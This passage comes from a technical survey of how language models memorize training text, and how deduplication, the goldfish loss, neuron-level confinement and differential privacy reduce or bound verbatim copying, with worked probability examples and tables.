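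To explain why some sequences need more copies than others to be memorized, Eichin and colleagues compared the direction of weight change that would lower the model's loss on each sequence with the direction in which other training data moved the weights. For sequences with many copies, the other data tended to push the opposite way, so the model kept partly losing them and needed repeated exposure to recover. For the memorized sequences with few copies, the other data had almost no effect, so they could stay memorized without repetition. The exact prefix test was also somewhat fragile, since between 10% and 20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorized failed when the researchers reran it, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

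The counts may miss near-copies, so some of the rare sequences may be less rare than they appear. The analysis is also approximate, since it simulates updates at saved checkpoints instead of tracing the original run. But its findings on forgetting broadly agree with *Hubble*, in which Wei and colleagues inserted passages into only part of a training run. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the final 1-billion-weight model had not memorized them by the tests used. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when the copies were spread evenly. A developer could therefore put sensitive text early in training, although the model may retain more than the tests detect.

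Larger models may also have an advantage partly because they forget less. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained models of 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In simpler simulations, small models briefly picked up a rare task and then lost it as updates for common tasks overwrote it, while large models kept enough of it to build on at the next exposure. The study tested tasks, not passages, so the link to verbatim memorization is only plausible. Still, it suggests that larger models are better partly because they can retain rare material, which matters for the later question of whether accurate learning requires some memorization.

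### Newer and larger models

Newer model families don't consistently memorize less than older ones of the same size. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models from six families on samples of their own training data, with 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation. Within each family, the memorization rate rose with the logarithm of model size, much as in 2022. Rates differed between families by a factor of up to 100. StarCoder, which trained only on code, completed nearly 10% of its sequences, while OLMo 1, a general model, had the lowest rate.

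OLMo 3 completed a smaller share of sequences than OLMo 2 at equal size. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OLMo 3's larger training corpus, about 6 trillion tokens, and note that the two families memorized a similar total number of sequences. If a corpus grows by half and the memorization rate falls by a third, the total amount of memorized text stays the same. Chen and colleagues credit deduplication with reducing memorization, but think that improvements in architecture and training have offset this reduction. In the book experiments, newer Llama models often memorized more than their predecessors of the same size.

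These comparisons are observational. Model families differ in data, training method and mix of text all at once, and the kind of text matters a great deal. In Pythia, about three quarters of the memorized sequences were code, mathematics or other highly structured text, while in OLMo 2 nearly half were free prose. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) held the model fixed and varied the data. It continued training one Pythia model on a million sequences from each of six sources, excluding any the model could already complete. The share memorized ranged from 0.015% for general web text to about 4.6% for a collection of company emails, roughly a 300-fold difference. Across Qwen models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the memorization rate by between 2.5 and 7, depending on the data, which is a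 large effect but much smaller than that of switching datasets.

Projecting these curves to frontier models is therefore risky. The largest *Hubble* model has 8 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many weights, and the Llama 3 models trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many. The extra size should increase memorization of a passage with a given number of copies and the extra data should reduce it, but no experiment here varies both over that range. The 2022 slope also cannot hold indefinitely, because at 19 points per tenfold increase in size from GPT-Neo's 40%, a model with about 2 trillion weights would complete every sequence in the sample.

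Small models also poorly predict which passages a larger model will memorize. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that checkpoints from a model's own training predict its final memorization better than smaller, fully trained models do. A developer would therefore have to start the expensive training run to get the better prediction.

Artificial test strings add further uncertainty, because models memorize some kinds much more easily than others. In the Pythia experiments, ordinary passages were usually easier to memorize than the same passages with their tokens shuffled, so random strings may understate the risk to real text. But *Train Once, Answer All* tested canaries, made-up strings that researchers place in the training data to see whether a model later reveals them, and the results depended heavily on their design. Canaries containing rare tokens left a clearer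 trace than strings written by a model or strings of random tokens. For the rare-token canaries, going from one copy to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk. A test with the wrong kind of canary could therefore make a training procedure look much safer, or much less safe, than it is for the documents people want to protect.

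## Experiments on deduplication and altered training losses

Models mostly memorize text they see many times, so developers can reduce memorization by removing repeated text before training. They can also change the loss so that the model never learns to predict certain tokens of a passage. Both methods need little enough computation for very large training runs, and both greatly reduce copying in experiments. Neither sets a limit on how much of a particular passage a model can reproduce.

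### Finding repeated text

C4, a widely used collection of 360 million web documents, contained one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times, although its makers had already removed some duplicates. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found this repetition while developing the two deduplication methods described in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. Both methods use shortcuts because comparing every pair of documents would take far too long.

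The method for exact repeats works as follows:

1. A program joins all the documents into one long sequence.
2. It lists every suffix, meaning the text from some position to the end, in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", the list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana.
3. It compares neighbors in the list. Repeated strings end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do because "ana" occurs twice in "banana".
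4. Where suffixes from two documents share at least 50 tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one of the documents.

The program stores only the starting position of each suffix, in a table called a suffix array, and its running time is proportional to the size of the data.

A single changed word can hide a copy from this method, so Lee and colleagues also looked for near-duplicates with a technique called MinHash. It treats each document as a set of five-token sequences. The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either. To avoid comparing whole sets, the program applies many random scoring functions to each document's sequences and keeps the lowest score from each function. Two documents get the same lowest score from a given function with probability s. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 scores per document, in 450 groups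 of 20, and examined a pair further only if all 20 scores matched in at least one group. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − s^20)^450,

which is over 99% at s = 0.8, about 30% at 0.7 and under 2% at 0.6. The program then computes the edit distance for the selected pairs and treats documents that are more than 80% alike as copies.

Both methods miss some obvious copies. Suppose someone changes every twentieth token of an article. Each change alters the five sequences that contain it, so the copy keeps three quarters of the original's sequences and s falls to about 0.6. MinHash will probably miss the copy, although 95% of its tokens match the original. The exact method will also miss it, because no unchanged run is longer than 19 tokens.

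MinHash removes whole documents, while the exact method removes only the shared passage. MinHash therefore leaves a long quotation in place if the documents containing it are otherwise different. Lee and colleagues warn that the exact method can strip out credits, which often repeat across pages, so that a model learns the content without its source. The exact method removed 7.2% of C4's tokens, while MinHash flagged 3.0% of its documents.

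### What deduplication achieves

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and counted the tokens that were part of a run of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass through the data | After two passes |
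|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced copying by roughly a factor of ten after one training pass. Copying rose again in both deduplicated models after a second pass, probably because they had then seen everything twice. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often a small model reproduced training sequences, regardless of how many copies of each sequence the data contained. Training several times on deduplicated data therefore loses part of the benefit.

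Models trained on deduplicated data predicted held-out text about as well as the original model or slightly better, although they had trained on less text. They did worse only on held-out documents with near-copies in the original training data, which gave the original model an unfair advantage.

Kandpal and colleagues ran a larger test on two of these models, the original and the one trained without repeated passages. In a million samples each, the original model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data and the deduplicated model produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. The remaining copies were still easy to pick out. A test that compares the model's probability for a text with another model's scored 0.88 and 0.87 for the two models at separating copied from new output, where 0.5 is guessing.

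Deduplication soon became normal practice. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an open model with 20 billion weights, reports that every larger model with well enough documented data used some form of it, except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1. The computation required long limited how thoroughly developers could deduplicate, and the Pile's developers deduplicated only its noisiest parts. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that running MinHash on graphics processors has since cut the time from weeks to hours. Some newer methods compare documents by meaning, and another gives repeated text less weight in training instead of deleting it.

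These improvements leave fewer copies in the training data, but they don't eliminate memorization. Carlini and colleagues attribute the memorization that remains after deduplication to copies that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of data will miss. The Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile still memorized many sequences, and *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) took 20,000 of them per model from a public list.

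### The goldfish loss

Deduplication changes the data and leaves the training procedure alone. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) do the reverse in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*. The model reads every token of its training text, but the loss skips a fixed fraction of them, so nothing directly teaches the model to predict those tokens. The goldfish loss is

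L = −(1/|G|) · Σ G_i · log P(x_i | all earlier tokens),

where G_i is 0 if the loss skips token i and 1 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count.

A hash function decides which tokens to skip. It turns the tokens just before a given position into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. To drop one token in four, the program skips a token whenever this number is below 0.25. Here is an example that treats each word as a token and hashes only the three preceding words, with invented hash values:

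| Preceding words | Next word | Hash value | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry left | the | 0.71 | Yes |
| ferry left the | island | 0.12 | No |
| left the island | at | 0.55 | Yes |
| the island at | dawn | 0.83 | Yes |

The trained model may have learned to predict "at dawn" after "The ferry left the island". But given only "The ferry left the", it has to predict the next word from general patterns in English. If it predicts "harbor", it is continuing a text it was not trained on, and the rest of the sentence will probably differ too.

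To reproduce a passage, a model trained with the goldfish loss must guess every token the loss skipped, and the probabilities of those guesses multiply. A model that has memorized a 48-token continuation and gives each token a probability of 99.9% produces the whole continuation 95% of the time. If the loss skipped 12 of the 48 tokens and the model gives each of those a probability of 50%, it succeeds about once in 4,200 tries. If the skipped tokens are easy to guess, at 95% each, it succeeds 52% of the time. The goldfish loss therefore protects surprising text better than predictable text, and long passages better than short ones.

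The program uses a hash because it must skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage. If it chose them at random each time, a token in a passage that appears ten times would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of being skipped in every copy, and the model would eventually learn the whole passage. Skipping every fourth position also fails, because copies start at different positions in the training sequences.

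The number of tokens in the hash also matters. If the hash covers only seven tokens, the program might always skip "Power" after "the Los Angeles Department of Water and", and the model would never learn the agency's name. Hans and colleagues used 13 because runs of 13 tokens rarely recur except in copied text.

### Tests of the goldfish loss

To provoke as much memorization as possible, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with a goldfish loss that dropped one token in four from the loss calculation. In a more realistic test, they trained 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times. The models trained with one token in three or four dropped reproduced these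 passages barely more than a model that had never seen them. When one in four was dropped, 81% of first departures from the original text came exactly at a dropped token, which supports the explanation of why the method works.

Scores on standard benchmarks did not drop systematically. The method slows learning somewhat because fewer tokens contribute to each update. A model that skips one in four tokens has to process 26.7 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 20 billion.

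An attacker can also search for the missing tokens. Hans and colleagues tried beam search, which repeatedly extends the most probable candidate continuations, in this case keeping 30 at a time. Models trained with one token in three dropped from the loss resisted it, but extraction became easier as fewer tokens were dropped. The search is especially easy for short secrets. If each digit of a 16-digit card number is one token and the loss skips four, 10,000 candidates remain, and the card's check digit rules out nine tenths of them.

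The goldfish loss also does little to hide whether a passage was in the training data. A test based on the loss alone, set to wrongly flag one unseen passage in 1,000, identified over 95% of the Wikipedia passages with the ordinary model but under 10% when training dropped one token in three or four from the loss. A sharper test that also accounts for how well the text compresses still identified over 60%. Hans and colleagues say the method "comes with no guarantees".

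*Democratizing AI* (2025) tested the goldfish loss on larger models, continuing to train models of 70 and 405 billion weights on Wikipedia text while skipping half the tokens on average. Exact copying of that text stayed near the level for unseen text. It rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already memorized some of the skipped tokens in its original training, which the goldfish loss could not undo.

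*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes what are probably the largest models trained from scratch this way. Swiss universities trained these open models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. They skipped only one token in 50, and their hash covered the 50 preceding tokens. At that rate, a 50-token passage has a 36% chance of containing no skipped token, so the setting mainly protects longer text.

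*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) compares the ordinary training loss with the goldfish loss in models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, trained on 83 billion tokens that included passages from books. The 8-billion-weight model with the ordinary loss was trained on 500 book excerpts, repeated 128 times each. For 248 of them, it reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly from a 50-token prompt. The goldfish loss kept copying low at all three sizes, although copying rose slightly in the largest model for the most repeated text. Effects on benchmarks were small and mixed. On ARC-E, the 8-billion-weight model scored 76.9% with the goldfish loss and 76.0% with the ordinary loss, while the 3-billion-weight model scored 71.8% and 73.7%, respectively.

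The full-size Apertus models also trained on book excerpts with up to 128 copies each. Given 500 tokens of such an excerpt, the 70-billion-parameter model's continuation shared an average run of about six tokens with the original, compared with five for books it had never seen. The goldfish loss can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had memorized everything except the skipped tokens should usually copy a few dozen tokens before reaching one. Dilution is a likely cause, since 128 copies are about 180 times rarer in 15 trillion tokens than in 83 billion. Without a model of the same size trained with the ordinary loss, we can't tell how much the goldfish loss contributed.

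The Apertus models still memorized some text, largely reproducing 22 of 10,672 excerpts. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible, which appear across the web in different layouts. The project's book files had a line break about every 21 tokens, so almost every 50-token window differs from the same passage on a web page that breaks its lines elsewhere. The hash then picks different tokens to skip, and a token skipped in one version has a 98% chance of counting toward the loss in the other. Two layouts are therefore enough to teach the model nearly the whole text. Hans and colleagues had recommended standardizing text before hashing to avoid this problem. That may work for differences in spacing, but not for edited or translated copies.

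The goldfish loss seems to hurt performance more in fine-tuning, where a model trains further on a small dataset. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), models fine-tuned with it still memorized about 6% of the material on average and lost about 5% in performance. A penalty on copied word sequences did marginally better on both.

### Confining memorized text to part of the model

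A developer could try to confine memorization to a part of the network that can later be removed. The simplest version lets repeated text change only certain neurons and all other text change only the rest. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested this in *Memorization Sinks* and found that it made the model worse in two ways. Most of the network learned nothing from the repeated text, which may be of high quality, and the two parts came to depend on each other, so removing one damaged the other.

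Their own method gives each repeated sequence its own small set of neurons, which are active only for that sequence. The remaining neurons train on everything. In ordinary training, a model partly forgets a memorized passage between exposures and relearns it across the whole network. Here the passage's own neurons retain it because other text can't overwrite them, so the shared neurons are less likely to store it. The developer switches off all the passage-specific neurons before release.

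Ghosal and colleagues trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on web text mixed with repeated children's stories. Ordinary training left the loss on the repeated stories about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the special neurons closed more than half of this gap without making the model worse on held-out text, and the model did better than one trained on deduplicated data. Much of the gap remained, so the shared neurons still held some of the stories. The developer has to know which sequences are copies of each other. The method tolerated errors in up to 10% of these labels, but like deduplication, it misses copies that nobody has identified.

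Xu and colleagues suggest an even easier change: placing sensitive text deep inside a training sequence instead of at its start. Their models relied heavily on the first tokens of a sequence to recall the rest, and recall fell sharply when the prompt came from further in. Moving text deeper made it harder to extract without reducing general performance. However, longer prompts recovered part of the lost recall, so some of the text was still in the weights.

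### Removing text after training

Developers can also try to remove memorized text from a finished model. Ghosal and colleagues trained small models on 20,000 children's stories, along with 100 stories repeated 128 times, and then disabled the neurons most responsible for the repeated ones. This method removed repeated strings of random tokens with little harm, but it did more damage or worked less well on natural stories. Tests that use random canaries may therefore make removal look easier than it is for real documents. Other interventions look more promising. Eichin and colleagues suppressed memorization in finished Pythia models by altering a small set of influential weights, and *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* reports success with removing redundant attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens.

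A provider usually has to know about a particular passage before removing it, and further training may bring the text back. For example, the Llama 3.1 chat model resumed copying after training on Murakami's novels, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite a similar attack that recovered thousands of training examples from GPT-4 and Llama 2. The developers had trained these models to behave well rather than edited out specific text, so we can't tell from these cases whether targeted removal is reversible. A provider would have to fine-tune the edited model and test it again to find out.

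### What a provider can truthfully claim

Deduplication can give a definite guarantee, but only about the training data. If a program has removed every repeated run of 50 tokens, then no such run occurs in two documents. The data may still contain a poem with different line breaks, a 40-token quotation or a French translation of an English article, and a model can learn the original, or something close to it, from any of these. Some guarantees designed for copyright assume a "golden dataset" that contains each protected work only once, so duplicates missed in this way would weaken them too.

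Ippolito and colleagues point out that deduplication also doesn't guarantee anything about the one copy that remains. No theorem derives a maximum probability of extraction from the number of copies. The goldfish loss doesn't provide such a bound either, since the model can learn a skipped token from an altered copy or guess it.

| Step | Truthful claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact deduplication | No run of 50 tokens occurs in more than one training document | Altered copies, shorter quotations, translations, repeated passes through the data |
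| Near-duplicate removal | The program very probably found every pair of documents above a stated similarity | Less similar copies, and passages shared by different documents |
| Goldfish loss | The loss skipped the same tokens wherever the preceding tokens were identical | Copies with another layout, short passages, searches for the missing tokens |
| Removal after training | The listed passages did not come out in the tests that the provider ran | Unlisted passages, stronger attacks, further fine-tuning |

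A provider can add measurements to any of these claims, if it says which model it measured and how. For example, *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which presents a collection of Portuguese web text, reports that when a model was prompted with the first half of sampled documents, over 99% of its continuations matched the original for six words or fewer. Such results apply to one set of weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the Apertus models on a further 2 to 4 trillion tokens, so the earlier results may no longer hold, and its evaluation chapter has no section on verbatim memorization.

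If a provider tests 10,000 random passages and extracts none, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of passages are extractable. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 150 billion passages of 100 tokens, so up to 45 million of them could still be extractable.

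## What differential privacy proves about copying

Differential privacy bounds the probability that an attacker can extract a passage from a model. The bound depends on ε and δ, on how many training sequences contain the passage, and on how likely the attacker would be to produce it from a model that never saw it. Deduplication alone limits how many copies the model sees but gives no such bound.

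### From the definition to a copying probability

Suppose one training sequence contains a passage that appears nowhere else in the data. A developer trains one model with that sequence and one without it, and an attacker tries to extract the passage from each. Let p₀ be the attacker's chance of success without the sequence and p₁ the chance with it.

DP limits how far the probability of any set of outcomes can differ between the two training runs. We can choose the set S of all weights from which this attacker would produce the passage. The probability that training ends in S is then the attacker's chance of success, so the definition gives

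p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ.

The inequality also holds when the attack involves chance, such as sampling from the model, because it holds for every sequence of random choices and therefore for the average over them.

The limit applies to the weights, so it holds for any attack that computes on them, whether the attacker sends a billion prompts, reads the weights directly, or uses a method nobody has invented yet. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Stock, Shilov and colleagues, 2022) uses the same argument for language models. The argument also covers further fine-tuning, which brought copyrighted text back out of the Llama 3.1 chat model. Fine-tuning a model trained with differential privacy on other data can't recover a passage with more than the stated probability, as long as the new data don't help the attacker guess it.

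The bound loosens as an attacker makes more guesses, but not as they send more prompts. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, analyze an attacker who prompts the model without limit and then submits a list of m guesses. If the secret is equally likely to be any of N possibilities, p₀ is m/N. They also construct a private procedure and an attack that reach the bound exactly, which shows that it can't be improved in general.

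The guarantee doesn't limit an attacker who already has the passage, since p₀ is then 1. It also covers only the parts of development done with differential privacy. For example, Google built VaultGemma's token vocabulary without it, though single tokens are too short to hold a passage. Because the probability is over training runs, the theorem doesn't rule out that a particular model leaks the passage.

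### Two worked examples

VaultGemma has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose an attacker could guess each token of a 50-token passage with probability one half if the model had not trained on it. The chance of guessing the whole passage, p₀, is then 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying p₀ by e², about 7.4, gives 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Adding δ, which is about 17,000 times larger, limits the attacker's chance of success to at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in nine billion, if the model did train on the passage.

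For a random six-digit number and a single guess, p₀ is 10⁻⁶ and δ hardly matters. The bound is 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 135,000. With 1,000 guesses, p₀ rises to 0.1% and the bound to 0.74%.

The assumed p₀ of 2^−50 is probably too high for this passage. Cooper and colleagues used four unseen books as controls for Llama 3.1 70B. Apart from quotations, the most predictable 50-token ending in those books had a probability of at most 10⁻²¹, nearly a million times lower than p₀. However, a cleverer attack than plain sampling might succeed more often.

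For text as short as 10 tokens, VaultGemma's ε and δ rule out very little copying. If we set p₀ to OLMo 2 32B's success rate on unseen 10-token Wikipedia endings, about 1.8%, the bound at ε = 2 is about 13.6%. That is higher than OLMo's success rate on its own training data, even though OLMo was trained without differential privacy.

The theorem is exact, but we can calculate p₀ exactly only for secrets that someone chose at random. For natural text, we have to measure or assume it.

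### Several copies of one passage

To find the bound for repeated text, add the copies one at a time. Each addition changes the data by one unit, so it multiplies the previous bound by e^ε and adds δ. After two copies the limit is e^(2ε) · p₀ + δ(1 + e^ε), and after k copies it is

e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1),

where the fraction is the sum 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). This is group privacy. In effect ε becomes kε, and δ grows by the fraction. The table applies it to VaultGemma's figures.

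| Copies | kε | δ term | Limit for a six-digit number, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | none |
| 10 | 20 | 8.4 × 10⁻³ | none |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 | none |
| 13 | 26 | 3.4 | none |

For the 50-token passage, the δ term makes up nearly all of the bound in every row. At 13 copies it exceeds 1, so the bound no longer limits the probability. The six-digit number loses its protection at seven copies.

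Lowering ε delays the point at which the bound becomes empty much more than lowering δ does. The bound for the passage becomes empty at 24 copies with ε = 1 and δ unchanged, but at 16 copies with ε = 2 and a δ a thousand times smaller.

Unfortunately, this rule stops working at about the number of copies where ordinary models start to reproduce passages, which was around 16 in one of the *Hubble* experiments. So the generic bound is strongest for rare text, which models seldom memorize anyway, and gives no guarantee for heavily copied text. Developers therefore have good reason to deduplicate before private training. Near-copies that deduplication misses also weaken the bound. We can count them as further copies, which raises k, or treat them as part of the remaining data, which raises p₀ because a model can learn the passage from them.

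### Analyses specific to DP-SGD

The group rule applies to every private procedure, so it has to allow for the worst one. Developers almost always use DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient, sums the gradients in a batch and adds random noise at every step. An analysis that uses these details can prove a tighter bound.

*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) gives a tighter bound for an example that appears k times in the training data. DP-SGD draws each batch at random, so the k copies rarely all land in the same batch, and the bound accounts for how many do. In a benchmark with 2,000 training steps and a 1% chance that any example enters a batch, ε grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, even when it was near 50. Under the generic rule, ε grew exponentially, and at a low noise level a standard software library returned an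 infinite ε for nine or more copies.

*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) reports a similar gap. For 16 copies, with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the generic rule allowed fewer than 100 training steps and the specific analysis more than 1,000. With high noise and rare sampling, the generic rule was close to exact for a single step, so most of the looseness in that setting built up over many steps. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) explains that generic conversions lose so much because they can combine worst cases that no single procedure and dataset could produce together.

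A simple case shows how large the difference can be. Imagine a procedure that adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise just once. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) measures its privacy with a single number, ρ, and proves that k copies turn ρ into exactly k²ρ. From ρ, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, derive the limit

exp(−(√ln(1/p₀) − √ρ)²),

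which holds while ρ is below ln(1/p₀). With ρ = 0.04, the procedure has an ε of about 2 at VaultGemma's δ. For the 50-token passage, the limit is then 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ for one copy, 3 × 10⁻⁷ for ten and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 13, and it becomes empty only at 30. VaultGemma's training doesn't follow this formula exactly, because it draws random batches over many steps. But Google published the noise level, batch size and number of steps, so someone could calculate a proper group bound for it, which may well hold beyond 13 copies.

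Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) point out in *That which we call private* that a sharper analysis lowers the proven limit on a training procedure's privacy loss without changing the actual loss.

### What counts as one unit

For VaultGemma, k is the number of 1,024-token sequences that contain the text, which can differ from the number of documents in either direction.

A short passage that occurs once usually sits inside a single sequence, so the one-copy bound applies. But a document can run from one sequence into the next. If the boundaries fall at random, a 100-token passage has about a 10% chance of being split. A split passage affects two sequences, which raises the δ term to a still tiny 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

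Google also repeated some documents on purpose. It drew from many collections, favoring the better ones, and could draw the same document up to seven times, though the limit was fewer than three for most collections. For a short document drawn seven times, ε is 14 and the δ term is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 48,000. If the same text also appears in a second document that Google drew seven times, there are 14 copies and the generic bound guarantees nothing.

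A book might fill about 100 sequences. If the whole book is the unit, ε is 200 and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The limits for individual sequences still bound verbatim copying, though. Reproducing the whole book requires reproducing every sequence in it, so the chance can't be higher than for any one of them. If each sequence occurs only once and is hard to guess, that chance is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The chance of extracting a long passage from at least one of the 100 sequences is at most the sum of their separate limits, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

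But p₀ must now account for what the model learns from the other 99 sequences, which may repeat a refrain or quote an earlier chapter. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much the model learns about characters and plot, since these recur throughout the book. And it fails for a famous novel that appears dozens of times in the training data.

One person's writing is the hardest case to protect. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had written two emails, the average was 13.2, and one sender had written 5,049. If every email were a separate unit with VaultGemma's guarantee, the median sender would have a fairly strong guarantee (ε = 4), but a sender with the average number of emails would have none under the generic rule. A phone number in a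 sender's email signature would be about as exposed as a passage copied into each of their emails.

Chua and colleagues tested two ways to make the person the unit of privacy. A developer can keep at most k emails from each sender and use group privacy, or can sample whole users at random, average each user's gradients, and limit the size of that average. Both methods require the developer to know who wrote each text, which is seldom possible with web text. Even then, the guarantee covers only what a person wrote, not copies of their address that other people may have posted.

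### The whole corpus

VaultGemma's δ is a chance of about one in nine billion, and its 13 trillion training tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences. The published guarantee therefore allows an average of about 1.4 sequences (δ times the number of sequences) to leak in each training run, even if every sequence is unique and impossible to guess.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, say that meaningful protection requires a δ of at most 1 divided by the number of training examples. For VaultGemma, that limit is about 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹, which its δ slightly exceeds. Keeping the expected number of leaked sequences to at most 0.001 would require a δ about 1,400 times smaller than VaultGemma's.

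DP-SGD doesn't fail by publishing a whole sequence at random, though. The same training run satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, and with Gaussian noise a moderately larger ε comes with a far smaller δ. In the one-step example above, the limit for a single 50-token passage was 9 × 10⁻¹⁵, and multiplying that by 12.7 billion gives about one in 9,000. The figure of 1.4 is what one published pair allows, and a developer who published the whole curve of pairs could probably prove a much lower limit on leakage. Google's tests, which a later section covers, detected no memorized passages.

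### Why a large ε can still protect long text

Researchers often treat any ε much above 1 as weak, because it may not hide whether a text was in the training data. Reconstructing a long passage is much harder than detecting its presence, and Balle and colleagues defined reconstruction robustness to capture this difference. A training procedure has this property if no attacker can recover an unknown training example, to within a chosen error, with more than a chosen probability. The attacker knows every other example, the training method, the final weights and the likely contents of the missing example. With δ = 0, the attacker's chance of success is at most e^ε times that of someone who ignores the model and submits the best single guess.

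The definition explicitly allows for errors, so it also covers near-copies. Suppose again that an attacker guesses each of 50 tokens with probability one half, but now succeeds with up to five wrong tokens. There are about 2.4 million ways to choose which tokens are wrong, so p₀ rises from 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁹. VaultGemma's guarantee then limits the attacker's chance of success to about one in 64 million, compared with one in nine billion for exact copies. This limit is about 140 times weaker but still very strong.

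Longer passages are better protected because they tend to be less predictable. Unpredictability can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the attacker's chance of guessing the passage. Multiplying that chance by e^ε cancels about 1.44 bits per unit of ε, or about 14 bits at ε = 10. Ignoring δ, a passage with 50 bits still has about 36 left, while the question of whether a text was in the training data has only one bit to begin with. Balle and colleagues prove a general version for examples with d numerical components. If the attacker knows little about the example and ε grows more slowly than d, the chance of reconstruction shrinks exponentially as d grows.

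Experiments suggest the same. Hayes and colleagues attacked image classifiers using the noisy gradient from every training step, which a real attacker would rarely have. The attack began to work only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small color photographs. It used little prior knowledge of the images, and a better attack might succeed at a lower ε.

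Stock and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with a canary, "John Doe's credit card number is" followed by 16 random digits. Without differential privacy, the model gave the correct number a probability of 67%. With DP-SGD, the leakage was so small that they made the canary up to 280 times more frequent than ordinary text to measure it. Even at the lowest noise level, they could not fully recover the number.

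But the fine-tuning experiments of Hu and colleagues showed that ε alone doesn't determine the risk. Hayes and colleagues trained handwriting classifiers with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ throughout, but varied the chance that each example entered a batch and adjusted the noise to compensate. The attacker had to identify which of ten candidates was in the training data. When each example had a 1% chance of entering a batch, their limit on the attacker's success was about 20%, and their best attack achieved about 15%. With a 99% chance, the limit was about 35% and the attack achieved about 32%. The generic formula gives no useful limit here, since e⁴ times one tenth is more than 5 and a probability can't exceed 1.

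### Short and guessable secrets

One objection is that length protects only the text that is hardest to extract. The details people most want to keep private are often short, and a large ε leaves them exposed. The table gives the generic limits for a single guess at a secret that occurs in one sequence, using VaultGemma's δ.

| What the attacker must guess | p₀ | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 10 |
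|---|---|---|---|
| 50-token passage | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ten random digits | 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Six random digits | 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2% |
| Four random digits | 10⁻⁴ | 0.07% | over 99.99% |
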